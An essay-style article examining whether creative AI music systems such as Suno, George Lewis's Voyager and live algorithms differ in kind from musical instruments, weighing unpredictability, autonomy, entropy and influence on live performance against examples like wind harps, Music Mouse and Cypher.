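# Whether agency and autonomy set creative AI apart from musical instruments and tools

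## Instruments, creative systems and the claim that separates them

People have long made music with devices they control, and some newer devices turn a short written request into a whole song. Some composers, engineers and philosophers hold that a creative AI differs in kind from a violin or a synthesizer because it acts for itself. Others regard it as a more elaborate instrument. The disagreement spans the philosophy of creativity, the study of interactive music, and computational creativity, the field that builds and studies software whose behaviour observers would call creative. Much of it depends on the words "agency" and "autonomy", which different writers use for quite different things.

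A violinist sets the pitch with a finger of the left hand, and the loudness and tone with the speed, pressure and position of the bow, and can change any of these while the note lasts. A composer may have fixed the order of the notes, and the violin's maker fixed its range and much of its sound, but the violin itself chooses nothing. The company Suno makes software that generates songs from typed requests. Its help page for beginners, *Android Create*, gives "A rap song about flying dinosaurs" as a sample request. A user who types this and taps a button gets two versions of a song. The user has chosen the subject and genre, while the software has determined the words, beat, voice and length, which the user discovers by listening.

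Saying that software "decides" in this way means only that several outcomes were open when the user stopped giving instructions, and that the workings of the software fixed one of them. It implies nothing about a mind. The line between the two cases also depends on how the software is used. The models in Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) let a user change one word of a lyric and keep the rest of the song, or have a gospel choir sing the chorus. A user who listens to a song and corrects it in this way takes back many of the decisions. A user can also leave more to the software by choosing v6-wild, a variant in the same release that the company describes as less predictable and more varied.

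### What counts as an instrument

An instrument is a device that a player controls to make music. "Tool" is a broader term for anything a person uses for their own purpose, including violins, mixing desks and pencils. A creative system is software that makes some of the decisions that shape a piece of music or other work.

Scholars have never agreed on how to define a musical instrument. *What is a musical instrument?*, by the musicologist Kvifte, collects several definitions. Erich von Hornbostel included anything a person can use to produce sound intentionally, which would make a typewriter an instrument. Ludwik Bielawski described an instrument as a transformer that turns body movements into musical gestures. The composer Joel Chadabe added that a professional performer needs an instrument that shows the audience that the performer is necessary and in control of the music, and that such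 an instrument must behave predictably in at least some respects. Kvifte himself thinks the concept has always been blurred and that researchers may be better off leaving it that way.

Chadabe's emphasis on control suits the violin but fits some other instruments less well. A music box has no player in any meaningful sense, since someone winds it and the mechanism does the rest. Yet Herbert Heyde, who analysed instruments into human and mechanical elements, counted it as an instrument with only mechanical elements. Chadabe himself used the term "interactive instruments" for devices whose output the performer cannot fully predict, so that performer and device react to each other and share control of the music. Kvifte observes that this description is symmetrical enough that both could be called performers.

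Such a device is both an instrument and a creative system, and the definitions need to allow for that. If "instrument" meant a device that makes no decisions, instruments would differ from creative systems by definition, and the difference would not be a finding about the machines.

Instruments also contain decisions that their players never made. Magnusson argues in *Of epistemic tools* that digital instruments have more musical theory built into them than acoustic ones do. For instance, if an app offers only the notes of one scale, its designer has already ruled out the others. With a creative system, it is often much harder to tell whether the system made a choice or passed on its designer's.

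### Creativity, and software meant to have it

Psychologists mostly use the standard definition of creativity, which says that a thing is creative if it is original and effective. Kim and Runco report in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that this definition is widely accepted. "Effective" means serving some purpose or having some worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of a meaningless string of letters, which can be new but worthless.

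The philosopher Margaret Boden adds a third element, surprise. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she describes a creative person as someone who can produce thoughts or objects that are new, valuable and surprising. An idea need only be new to the person who has it, so a twelve-year-old who independently thinks of an image from *Macbeth* has been creative. Surprise varies in strength. An idea may simply be improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby, it may fit a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed, or it may have seemed impossible until someone had it.

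The standard definition of creativity applies to products. A song can meet it regardless of who or what made the song, or how, so the definition does not determine whether a song generator is more like a violin or a violinist. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* assesses products separately from the process behind them. It examines AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It argues that their outputs are creative, though not at the most sophisticated levels, but that the agents still lack key aspects of creativity when judged by their process and its personal and social side.

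The claim that an AI acts for itself is a claim about process, and so are the usual replies to it. Boden (2009) lists several in *Computer Models of Creativity*, including that the creativity is really the programmer's and that the machine has no consciousness, desires or values and so cannot appreciate what it is doing. Boden does not think science can settle whether computers could "really" be creative, and considers it a philosophical question with no clear answer.

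In *Computational Creativity* (2012), Colton and Wiggins define their field as the philosophy, science and engineering of systems that, by taking on particular responsibilities, show "behaviours that unbiased observers would deem to be creative". They include "responsibilities" to exclude support tools such as Photoshop, and "unbiased" because they think people are too ready to give the credit to programmers and users.

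Colton and Wiggins want software to be more than a tool partly because they do not regard writing a sonata as a problem to solve. They want programs that produce things of cultural value, preferably in ways that would be difficult or impossible for people. They also want programs to get credit only for the creative work they do. If a programmer reads a thousand computer-written poems and publishes the one good one, they say, the program is at best a muse, because the programmer did so much of the creative work. They were willing to accept lower quality so that programs could do more of that work themselves. In one of Colton's projects, a program that took over more of the work of making a poem wrote what readers would see as worse poems than a simpler program that filled in templates.

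Colton and Wiggins's last reason was a forecast that people would come to expect new jokes, recipes and pictures on demand, more than human artists could supply, and so "autonomously creative software will be necessary". Companies like Suno now meet the demand for songs, at least. But users can type in a sentence and get a song without settling whether the software is creative or anything more than a tool. The forecast may have been right about the market without supporting the philosophical claim. Colton and Wiggins give reasons to try to build such software, but a definition based on what observers would call creative leaves open whether the observers would be right.

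### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to act rather than only be acted on. Autonomy is the degree to which a system, rather than its user or maker, determines its behaviour. People often use the words interchangeably, but *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them in its framework for describing how people and AI create things together. It defines autonomy as self-governance, the ability to operate from internal mechanisms, goals or principles without direct outside control. It defines agency by the difference a system makes to the creative work around it and how significant people perceive that difference to be.

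A system can therefore have a lot of autonomy but little agency. In 2019 the duo Dadabots started *Relentless Doppelganger*, a livestream of death metal that a neural network generates around the clock. In *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pons, Zukowski and colleagues count it among the works in which artists deliberately explore the absence of their own control. If the stream ran with nobody listening, the software would direct itself as much as before, but it would not affect any musician or any other piece of music.

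Gaggioli and colleagues state only that half of the distinction, but the other half also holds. The violin has had an enormous influence on music without directing anything. Its four strings are tuned in fifths, which makes some chords easy to play and others impossible, and composers have written for it accordingly for centuries. *Huí Sù* (2026), a paper on an AI-based instrument, uses the term "material agency" for this kind of influence, in which an instrument shapes musical ideas as well as transmitting the player's intention.

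A device can run unattended without being autonomous. A music box plays without a player, but its maker placed every pin on the cylinder, and the pins fix every note, so the mechanism itself determines hardly anything. This is also why arguments about creative software often bring up the programmer. A program that runs free of its user's control may still be doing exactly what its maker specified.

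Gaggioli and colleagues' notion of agency combines the effect a thing has with the effect people believe it has, and people can be wrong about its effect. It also comes in three grades, which they borrow from the sociologist Werner Rammert. Causal agency is the power to have effects, contingent agency is the ability to respond to circumstances and do one thing or another, and intentional agency is action with a purpose. They note that people often attribute intentional agency to things that may not have it. A violin has causal agency, so saying that an AI "has agency" without specifying which kind barely distinguishes it from an instrument.

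Engineers' use of the word "agent" is no better guide. *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026) surveys 184 systems for live music. It defines agents as intelligent, interactive systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and/or music generation", and adopts a common list of their traits: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and proactivity (taking the initiative). Yet the kinds of live music agent it names include intelligent instruments, synthesizers and programs that map gestures to sounds. This is a reasonable way to define a field for designers, but it means that the same system can be an "agent" in the survey and an instrument to the person playing it.

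### The form of the claim

In February 2023, doctoral students from Queen Mary University of London and from a Paris laboratory based at the music research institute IRCAM debated whether AI systems "escape the notion of being tools" (Bindi, Demerlé and colleagues, 2023, *AI (r)evolution*). In favour, the students noted that these systems bring surprise and unpredictability into creative work and can generate original pieces, which looks more like the work of a collaborator or a composer. Against, they noted that the systems still operate within limits that programmers and users set. They did not reach a verdict, and it is hard to see how they could have, since a system can surprise its user while staying within those limits.

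It helps to write the claim out as an argument:

1. Creative systems have some property, X.
2. Instruments lack X.
3. Having X makes a thing different in kind from things that lack it, and not just more elaborate.

If all three are true, creative systems differ in kind from instruments. The argument then depends on what X is. It might be unpredictability, meaning that the system produces things neither its user nor its maker foresaw. It might be influence on a performance, as when an improvising program changes what the human musicians play next. More demanding candidates are standards of the system's own, by which it judges and revises its work, and goals of its own, which it pursues whether or not anyone has asked it to.

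Each line of the argument sets a test. X must be true of the machine, meaning software that exists rather than software that someone might build. Consciousness would surely be an important difference, but nobody has shown that a song generator has it. X must also be false of the instrument. This applies to music boxes and Chadabe's interactive instruments as well as violins, unless the defender of the claim can justify excluding them without assuming the conclusion. The power to shape what a musician plays fails this test because a violin has it. Finally, X must matter. Unlike a violin, a song generator needs electricity, but no one thinks this makes it a musician. A property that matters should change something further, such as who made the work, who deserves credit for it, or whether a person using the system is playing it or working with it.

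These tests are hard to pass together. If X is defined loosely enough to be easy to find in the machine, it tends to be present in the instrument too. A definition strict enough to exclude every instrument requires someone to show that the machine meets it.

"Creative systems" covers improvising programs such as George Lewis's *Voyager*, song generators and AI agents. A property of one need not belong to the others, or appear in every use. Pons and colleagues collected 337 musical works made with AI and found that only a few artists had the software generate whole pieces. Most used it for parts of a piece, such as a bass line or a drum pattern, or for designing sounds, and some performed with it live as an instrument. The researchers attribute this partly to the artists' wish to stay in control and partly to their own selection, which left out people who make songs casually for entertainment.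 If they are right about the artists, much of the serious music made with AI comes from people who try to keep the software in the role of an instrument.

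## Unpredictability and loss of control

One candidate for the property that separates creative systems from instruments is unpredictability. The composer and AI researcher Ali Nikrang and four co-authors rely on it in *AI Creativity in the Light of Autonomy* (2024). They think AI puts artists in a completely new situation, for roughly these reasons:

1. Earlier instruments, tools and software always followed their users' expectations about what an action would lead to.
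2. The more a user can expect a system's output, the less creative the system is.
3. Autonomy follows directly from creativity, so creative systems act with some autonomy.
4. The more autonomously a system acts, the less people can control it.

The loss of control matters to them because artists have their own intentions, which such a system may not follow. A review by the legal scholar Palašta (2025) reports that the chapter separates non-creative systems from creative ones. Non-creative systems are predictable, easy to control and mainly serve as tools, while creative systems surprise their users and seem more like partners in the work. On this view, AI is not just another tool like the camera.

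It is plausible that AI music generators are less predictable than instruments. A pianist who presses middle C knows what will sound, while someone who types a request into Suno does not know what melody will come back. But this does not show that the generator is autonomous. Even if creative output is always unexpected, it does not follow that unexpected output is creative. Autonomy is also a separate matter from unpredictability, because whether a note is expected depends on what the user knows, whereas autonomy depends on what determined the note.

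### Lovelace and Turing on surprise

In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace allowed that a computer could produce unforeseen results but denied that it originated them. She was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a suitable form. She also imagined people inventing mathematical laws arbitrarily, setting the engine to work on them, and getting numbers they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little from this beyond philosophical amusement.

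A century later, Turing (1950) answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", often because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry and got it wrong. He expected a critic to attribute these surprises to a creative act in his own mind and give the machine no credit. He answered that recognising something as surprising takes as much of a creative act when it comes from a person or a book as when it comes from a machine.

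This refutes the variant but does much less against Lovelace's own claim, which was about where results come from, not whether anyone foresaw them. Turing's account of his surprises even slightly supports her claim, because if he had calculated properly he would have expected the result, and the machine would have behaved in exactly the same way.

Turing also thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Because this is false, merely working out consequences can have real merit. A program can therefore produce something valuable that nobody knew, even if its programmer wrote every rule. This is a good defence of what machines can produce, but it leaves open whether they direct themselves.

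Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the next one. He wanted to show that failing to discover the laws behind some behaviour does not prove there are none. The example also shows how much surprise depends on the observer, since a person with a listing of the program and enough patience could work out every output in advance.

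A program listing would not help much with a modern song generator, because large neural networks remain black boxes even to the people who create them, as Cybulski (2026) notes in *Commercial Generative AI as a Tool*. A song generator can therefore surprise experts as well as beginners, whereas the maker of a music box knows its tune. But people can know what a thing will do without understanding how it works. Cybulski mentions that even experts find it difficult to analyse how a violin's plates, bridge, soundpost and enclosed air act on one another, yet violinists manage without that analysis.

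Few people would say that the Game of Life directs itself, though its results are hard to predict. In the talk *Generative Music* (1996), the musician Brian Eno demonstrated the game, in which squares on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The rules fit in a few sentences and involve no chance, yet Eno pointed out that moving a single starting dot could produce a totally different history. Even someone who knows all the rules will usually have to run the game to find out what happens.

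*From Tools to Authors* (Arielli, 2024) quotes the artist Mario Klingemann, who says that nobody hearing a piano asks whether the piano is the artist. He says neural networks are a more complicated mechanism, but that this "doesn't change the roles". He is right that complication alone does not change them. Some complicated mechanisms might still do something a piano does not, but surprising results are poor evidence that they do.

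### Instruments that surprise their players

Wind chimes are a counterexample to the claim that earlier instruments *always* met expectations. Their maker chooses the number of tubes, the material and the pitches, but the wind determines which tubes sound and when. The aeolian harp, a more musical example, is a wooden box with strings stretched along it that people set in a partly open window. Air flowing past a string forms small vortices behind it, which make the string vibrate at its overtones, the higher notes that a string of that length and tension can produce. The wind's strength determines which overtone sounds, so even a harp with every string tuned to the same pitch can play several different notes, and its owner can't know in advance which ones it will play. Athanasius Kircher described the instrument in 1650, and it became popular in Romantic-era homes.

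A defender could reasonably limit the claim to instruments with players, since no one performs actions on wind chimes or wind harps whose consequences they could expect. But some instruments with players are unpredictable too, including those built around audio feedback and a violin in the hands of a beginner. Even if the wind harp doesn't count as an instrument in this narrower sense, it is still evidence against inferring autonomy from unpredictability. Its output is unexpected, yet it has next to no autonomy, because the wind and the person who tuned it determine nearly everything it plays.

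Music Mouse, a program that the composer Laurie Spiegel released in 1986, is harder to classify. The player moves a pointer over a grid with one keyboard along the bottom and another up the side. As Bigwood (2026) explains in *Eventide Music Mouse*, the pointer always sits where two pitches cross, and the program plays between one and four notes. The player picks a scale, a key and an articulation, and the program stays within those rules.

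The audio company Eventide rereleased Music Mouse in 2026. Eventide's *Music Mouse Quick Start Guide* states that the program is neither generative nor AI, and that every note depends on the cursor's movement and the rules the player has chosen. Only one setting involves chance, a mode that plays the notes of a chord in random order. But the program also has a pattern mode, in which the cursor begins to move automatically.

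Spiegel described the program both as an instrument and as something more. In her 1986 preface, which the music technology site CDM reprints, she wrote that it turns the computer into an instrument "which you can play", but she also wrote of logic letting the computer become an "actively participating extension of a musical person". In a 1987 television programme she recommended it to skilled players because "sometimes we want our habits broken up". Decades before song generators, she was offering musicians an instrument partly because it would not do what they were used to.

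Someone using Music Mouse for the first time will hear many notes they did not expect. After a few weeks, they will expect most of them. If unexpected output made a system autonomous, the program would have been autonomous on the first day and lost its autonomy as the user practiced, even though its code stayed the same.

### Autonomy and control can come apart

More autonomy does not have to mean less control, either. A producer might ask a session guitarist, hired to play on someone else's recording, to play sparsely in the verse, stay behind the beat and leave room for the singer. The guitarist follows these instructions but works out every note, often in ways the producer could not have imagined. If the producer dislikes the result, the guitarist plays the next take differently. The producer has excellent control over the recording even though the guitarist is highly autonomous.

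Composers also depend on unpredictability. In Terry Riley's *In C*, each musician moves through the same series of short phrases at their own pace. Eno describes the combinations as quite unpredictable. But the players follow Riley's instructions, and the result is recognisably his piece.

When a synthesizer has a loose connection, its pitch drifts, a note sticks, and turning the knob sometimes does nothing and sometimes does far too much. The player has lost control of it, and nobody can predict what it will do next. Turing used the term "error of functioning" for cases like this, where a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. The synthesizer no longer responds properly to the player, but that doesn't mean it is directing its own behaviour.

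The philosopher Daniel Dennett conceives of autonomy as self-control. *Human autonomy with AI in the loop* (Catena, Tummolini and Santucci, 2025) adopts this conception to study the effects of AI on its users. By this definition, a faulty synthesizer that its player cannot control is not autonomous, because it has no control over itself either. If autonomy instead meant whatever share of the outcome the user does not determine, more autonomy would mean less user control, but only by definition, and wind chimes would be among the most autonomous musical devices.

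Nikrang's own work suggests that the trade-off between unpredictability and control is not inevitable. Ars Electronica's *Between Inspiration and Loss of Control* describes Ricercar, a composition system that Nikrang has been developing since 2019. A musician supplies melodies, harmonies or rhythms and chooses settings such as tempo and key. Ricercar then suggests how the music might continue. The musician can accept, change or reject each suggestion, and so controls what ends up in the piece without having to foresee what Ricercar will suggest. In the same article, Nikrang calls AI "a tool with its own peculiarities" and says it will stay interesting in the long run only if people remain in control. Nikrang may be using "tool" more loosely than the chapter does, but the description fits poorly with the idea that creative systems are no longer tools.

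### Control and convenience

Convenience might explain why users of song generators have so little control, if autonomy does not. Cybulski, who builds instruments and interactive art, proposes that in any creative practice with tools, the easier a tool is for someone without experience to use, the less control it gives. Control here means how well the result matches what the user expected.

String instruments show how making an instrument easier to play can reduce the player's control. The cobza, a Romanian lute, has no frets, so a player can slide between notes and use any scale, but must learn to find every pitch. A guitar's frets make it easier to play in tune but remove most of the other pitches. A strumstick has frets only for the notes of a single scale. On an autoharp, the player presses a lever and felt pads mute every string that does not belong to the chord. Anyone can play a chord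 this way, but the player no longer shapes the sound of individual strings with the left hand. Cybulski places prompt-driven systems like Suno near the end of this range where the user has the least control. He concludes that they are not tools for creative expression, because a tool has to be under its user's control.

Nikrang's group and Cybulski agree that such systems are not ordinary tools, but for nearly opposite reasons. Nikrang's group thinks the systems have gained something beyond what tools have, while Cybulski thinks they are missing a feature of tools. Cybulski's account better fits how users regain control. A user who wants more say over a generated song can get it by learning more about music and giving more exact instructions, much as a player who moves from an autoharp to a guitar gains control but needs more skill.

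The inverse proportion between convenience and control is too simple, though. An expert finds a violin easier to play than a beginner does, and also has far more control over it. Cybulski answers that the years of practice count as the inconvenience. That is fair, but the scale then measures a person's total effort as well as the device.

Cybulski has worked with an instrument called the Dodecaudion, which has twelve faces, each with a sensor that detects how near a hand is. Its sounds depend entirely on how someone programs it. For a Spanish talk show, Cybulski programmed the sensors to adjust the volume and tone of a fixed four-chord loop together. Guests could get music out of it at once, but soon noticed that they were not really playing. In another version, the performer used six sensors to steer a drum machine and a synthesizer part, both of which generated some of their own material.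 Cybulski found that this gave performers enough influence to feel in charge.

The loop was more predictable than the partly self-running version but gave the performer less control. This is also a problem for defining control as a match with expectations, because by that definition someone who expects the loop and hears it has complete control. The talk show guests lacked the ability to affect the music.

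### Putting a number on unpredictability

Information theory has a standard measure of unpredictability, called entropy. Suppose a device picks each note independently from a set of notes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Its entropy per note, in bits, is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Shannon entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an observer would need to identify the next note. A fair four-sided die that picks among four notes gives 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. A rule that favours one note, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, gives about 1.36 bits, with 0.36 from the common note and 1.00 from the three rare ones together.

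Computers usually make "random" choices by calculating a list of numbers from a starting number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same list, so an observer who knows the program and the seed can work out the next note with certainty. For that observer, the note's probability is 1 and the entropy is 0. An observer who knows neither may find the same notes as unpredictable as rolls of a die.

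| Source of the notes | What the observer knows | Entropy per note |
|---|---|---|
| Fair four-sided die | The odds | 2 bits |
| Weighted rule | The odds | About 1.36 bits |
| Generator that uses four notes equally often | Neither program nor seed | About 2 bits |
| The same generator | Program and seed | 0 bits |

The last two rows describe the same device playing the same sequence of notes. Telling the observer the seed removes all the unpredictability without changing the device. This kind of entropy measures an observer's uncertainty given what they know, but a device's self-direction cannot depend on whether an observer knows the seed.

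The die has the highest entropy of the group but is the least self-directed, because nothing in it favours one note over another. The weighted rule has lower entropy because a person set it to make some notes more likely than others. Making all the notes equally likely would raise the rule's entropy from 1.36 bits to 2, matching the die, but would remove the only thing in it that resembled a musical choice.

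Real music software uses weighted rules like this. In his talk, Eno demonstrated a program by the company Sseyo that had about 150 kinds of rules, covering things like scale, harmony and the size of steps between notes. He could make a fifth more likely than a flattened fifth, for example. He said he had never heard the program play exactly the same thing twice. Random draws made the music unpredictable, but much of its character came from the odds Eno had set.

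In explaining the chapter, Palašta observes that AI almost never gives the same output twice, even for the same question. Much of this variation, too, typically comes from random draws. A developer who fixed the seed and kept everything else about the run the same would get the same song again. If the repeatable version is not autonomous, using a different seed each time does not make it autonomous.

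### Surprises that fit the music

Nikrang and his colleagues could fairly object that nobody thinks a die is creative. The argument is much stronger if limited to output that the user did not expect, that is not random, and that fits the music. This is close to Boden's requirement that a creative idea be valuable as well as surprising. It also resembles what the artist Philip Galanter calls "effective complexity", a mixture of order and disorder that Cybulski considers crucial to a satisfying work. Eno told his audience that he wanted "a certain level of surprise" but not big surprises, which he said he was too old for.

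The improved version excludes the die, which is random, and the broken synthesizer, whose noises fit the music only by luck. Song generators probably pass, because the chorus is usually in the right key and follows sensibly from the verse, even though the user does not know beforehand what it will be.

Some tape loops also pass this test. For one piece on *Music for Airports* (1978), Eno recorded sung notes on loops of different lengths, three of which repeated about every 23½, 26 and 30 seconds. The design had no randomness, but the loops almost never line up the same way twice, so they keep producing combinations Eno had not planned. These combinations sound good because Eno chose notes that would sound good together. An aeolian harp tuned to a five-note scale likewise sounds pleasant however the wind blows.

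A stricter reading of "fits" would require a system to respond to the particular piece. It would not be enough for its maker to have arranged for every combination to sound acceptable. The loops and the harp fail this test because neither would change if a pianist in the room changed key. An improvising program that listens to the pianist might pass, but so might Music Mouse. According to Eventide, moving the mouse while a pattern plays shifts the whole pattern around the player's gesture, and the notes stay in the chosen scale.

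The improved argument still doesn't explain what makes the output fit. Two programs could accompany a singer and play the same unexpected, beautiful chord under the last note. One looks the chord up in a table where a composer wrote down a chord for every note the singer might reach. The other generates a dozen candidates, compares each with the song so far and rejects eleven. The audience hears the same surprise and fit, but in the first case the composer plainly chose the chord. Even the second program may compare its candidates using a rule that the composer wrote. Kyle Jennings's account of creative autonomy excludes randomness as well, but it also requires a system to be able to judge its work without outside help and change the standards it judges by.

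## Influence on a live performance

A program that plays alongside people can change what they do next, even if a programmer wrote every rule in it. A saxophonist who hears the program play an unexpected chord may follow it, play against it or stop playing. This influence is another property that might separate creative systems from instruments, and people can observe it without knowing whether the program has standards or goals.

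### Solos and duets

In a book from the early 1990s, the composer Robert Rowe proposed a way to classify interactive music systems, which are computer systems that change their behaviour in response to music. Under the instrument paradigm, the computer analyses a performer's gestures and uses them to produce more than an ordinary instrument would. Under the player paradigm, the designer tries to build an artificial player with its own personality and behaviour. Rowe distinguishes the two by imagining one person playing with the system. The system is closer to an instrument if the result would seem like a solo, and closer to a player if it would seem like a duet.

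Rowe treats the instrument and player paradigms as ends of a continuum. Richard Teitelbaum's Digital Piano collection, for example, passes the notes of an acoustic piano through a chain of delays, transpositions and repetitions, and can send the results to other pianos driven by electromagnets. The music can become very dense, but Teitelbaum decides when to change the chain, using sliders and buttons during the performance, so Rowe considers the system closer to an instrument.

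Rowe places his own program, Cypher, at the player end. Cypher classifies incoming notes by features such as loudness, speed and register, and usually responds by transforming them. The user decides which features trigger which transformations. With the settings in one of Rowe's tutorials, Cypher responds to a single note with its mirror image around the E above middle C, so it plays an E flat in response to an F and a D flat in response to a G. If the performer plays a chord that fits within an octave, Cypher plays it back one note at a time. It also adds trills if the performer plays loudly. If the performer plays a wider chord quietly, Cypher does nothing.

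Rowe says that playing with Cypher is like playing a duet, because a musician hears its output as a complement to their own part. But with these settings, Cypher does exactly what the user has set up. If it is silent after a wide, quiet chord, the user hasn't connected anything to that kind of chord, though the silence might sound like a refusal.

Rowe also counts score followers as players. A score follower accompanies a soloist by matching the solo against a stored score and playing a stored accompaniment in time with it. The program adds a separate musical voice, so the result is a duet, but someone chose the accompaniment's notes in advance. Rowe's test is a good guide to how many parts a listener will hear, but a much weaker guide to what determines those parts.

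### How Voyager plays

The composer and trombonist George Lewis started work on *Voyager*, a program that improvises with people, in Amsterdam in 1985–86. The fullest description of how it works is in *Voyager* (Lewis 1993), the notes to a recording on which Lewis and the saxophonist Roscoe Mitchell play with the program.

A microphone picks up the player's sound, and a device converts it into digital note data for the program. The software then measures features such as volume, note length, register, interval size, the pitches used and how often the player is silent. It averages these measurements over time, producing a running description of the playing rather than a recording of it.

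*Voyager* can apply many of these measurements to its own output, so that it plays about as loudly or as sparsely as the person does. Random numbers determine other things, including melody, harmony, rhythm and orchestration, as well as whether and how the program reacts to the player. Rowe explains that the listening part of the program makes its findings available to the part that generates music, which may or may not use them. Lewis sets some of the probabilities himself, while others change with what the program hears. For instance, the chance that it will change its note lengths depends on a running measure of rhythmic complexity.

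*Voyager* builds its music from scales and note lengths in its memory, without any precomposed passages. On the 1993 recording it had 12 instrumental channels, each able to use any of 45 sounds Lewis had chosen, and the software ran on a single Apple laptop. The World (2018) describes the program as playing a virtual 64-piece orchestra.

If nobody plays, *Voyager* carries on, using random numbers in place of everything it would have taken from the player. It can also start a performance without waiting for anyone, as Lewis notes in *Timing and Phrasing in Voyager*. In 2004 he added a set of concurrent clocks that regulate the program's behaviour, which made its phrasing more supple. He thinks the decisions these clocks produce express his own design and wider cultural ideas about musical time, as well as what happens on stage.

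Lewis writes that *Voyager* "is not an instrument" and that performers therefore cannot control it. Performers who want it to play in a certain way must work out how that music is organised and start playing that way themselves. This gives them some power over the program, much as a person can sometimes calm a conversation by speaking quietly. But they can't count on it, because *Voyager* may not be responding to their playing at that moment. Rowe's description, that performers influence the program without controlling it, seems right.

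Lewis wrote the code, chose the sounds and set many of the odds. His control explains *Voyager*'s general style well but particular moments poorly. Suppose Mitchell holds a long note and the program abruptly switches from slow strings to fast woodwinds. Mitchell didn't choose the switch, and neither did Lewis when he wrote the software. The program's own workings determined it, so *Voyager* decided, in the thin sense that implies nothing about a mind. There may have been no musical reason for the switch, which may simply have resulted from a random number.

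### Live algorithms

Nobody controls *Voyager* from the computer during a concert. The researchers Tim Blackwell and Michael Young have made this independence a goal for a class of programs they call live algorithms. In *Live Algorithms for Music*, Young and Blackwell (2016) describe these as systems that can collaborate with human improvisers "proactively, on an equal basis". Young and Waterman, in *Live algorithms for music*, contrast them with the computer's established roles in live electronic music, as an instrument or a proxy.

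*NN Music* (2007) lists five attributes of a live algorithm: adaptability, empowerment, intimacy, opacity and unimagined music. It explores them in a system that trains a neural network on a musician's live playing and connects what the network learns to random processes that generate sound. The system hides these connections, so the musician has to discover them by playing.

Two of the attributes, empowerment and opacity, bear on whether such a system is more than an instrument. In *Agency and Distributed Creativity in Interactive Compositions*, Gioti (2021) describes empowerment as the ability to make decisions that influence later actions, and opacity as complex generative processes replacing linear links between input and output. Opacity doesn't distinguish the system from an instrument, because a violin's response isn't linear either. A little more pressure on the bow can turn a clear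 tone into a scrape. Empowerment is a more promising distinction, because a violin makes no decisions.

Young and Blackwell describe their definition as an ideal, and in *Live Algorithms* Blackwell explains how far the programs were from it. Most research at the time used models of natural systems in which complex behaviour emerges from simple parts. Human performers can also remember what they did earlier and relate it to the present, evaluate their playing and learn from it, and draw on a social and cultural context that gives the music meaning. Blackwell thought programmers could add a kind of memory, and speculated that live algorithms might need a culture of their own.

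A creative AI doesn't have to be the equal of human musicians to differ from an instrument. A session guitarist who follows a producer's instructions isn't on an equal basis with the producer, but is clearly not an instrument. Running without an operator, however, isn't enough to make the difference. Kim and colleagues quote an older definition of live music agents as programs that can "at a minimum operate independently of composer intervention during performance", but a music box can also do this.

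### Behavioural objects

Bown, Eldridge and McCormack (2009), in *Understanding Interaction in Contemporary Digital Music*, think musicians need a new vocabulary. In what they call the acoustic paradigm, a composer writes the music and a performer interprets it, using a passive instrument to produce the sound. Software fits this division badly because someone who writes a music program may be composing, building an instrument and settling parts of a future performance at once. They argue that what happens on stage can be understood only by considering how computers have changed the ways musicians work together before a performance.

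A "behavioural object" is software that can be at the centre of how people interact, both musically and socially. It can have performative agency, the ability to influence the outcome of a particular performance, and memetic agency, the ability to influence how musical styles change over time. The word "memetic" comes from Richard Dawkins's "meme", a piece of culture that spreads by copying.

A program can have much more memetic agency than performative agency, or the reverse. A drum program whose default beat turned up in thousands of songs would have a lot of memetic agency, even if it did nothing unexpected in any of them. A program that transformed one concert and was then lost would have performative agency but hardly any memetic agency.

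Memetic agency does not separate creative systems from instruments. The Roland TB-303, a bass synthesizer from the early 1980s, greatly influenced acid house, although its players controlled it with knobs and a simple sequencer. Written scores have influenced musical history even more, even though they do nothing during a performance.

Performative agency has a similar problem. Bown and colleagues replace the divide between active and passive things with a continuum, and they acknowledge that their notion, in its widest sense, would cover any object that resonates. Many cellos have a "wolf", a note near the natural resonance of the cello's body that stutters when someone plays it. Cellists learn to squeeze the instrument with their knees or avoid lingering on the note. A stone church with a long echo can make a choir sing more slowly. Both the cello and the church influence the outcome of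 a particular performance.

Supporters of actor-network theory, which describes people and things alike as participants in networks, might accept the church as an actor. Bown and colleagues could reply that a continuum still has ends, and that *Voyager* is much further along it than a cello. That may be true, depending on what increases along the continuum. If it is influence on the performance, the church might rank above *Voyager*, because a choir cannot ignore the echo, whereas Lewis can ignore *Voyager* for a minute and play whatever he likes.

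### Holding the player's part fixed

A better criterion would be where changes in the music come from. When two people improvise, each responds to the other, so it can be hard to tell from a recording of them who led. Suppose instead that a pianist records a few minutes of music in advance, including a long silence and a repeated phrase, and a program then plays along with it. The pianist cannot respond to the program, so if the music changes direction during the silence or the repeated phrase, the program must have changed it.

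The criterion is whether, with the player's input held fixed like this, a system ever does any of the following:

- begins musical material of its own during the silence
- refuses to respond to something it could have responded to
- redirects the music while the player's phrase stays the same.

In *The Machine as Autonomous Performer*, Bown, Gemeinboeck and Saunders describe a related measure of autonomy from the researcher Seth. A system shows evidence of autonomy if predicting its behavior requires knowing its own history as well as its external circumstances. If external circumstances are enough to predict everything it does, something outside the system governs it. Holding the input fixed is a practical way to look for evidence of autonomy, because any further change has to come from the system's own state.

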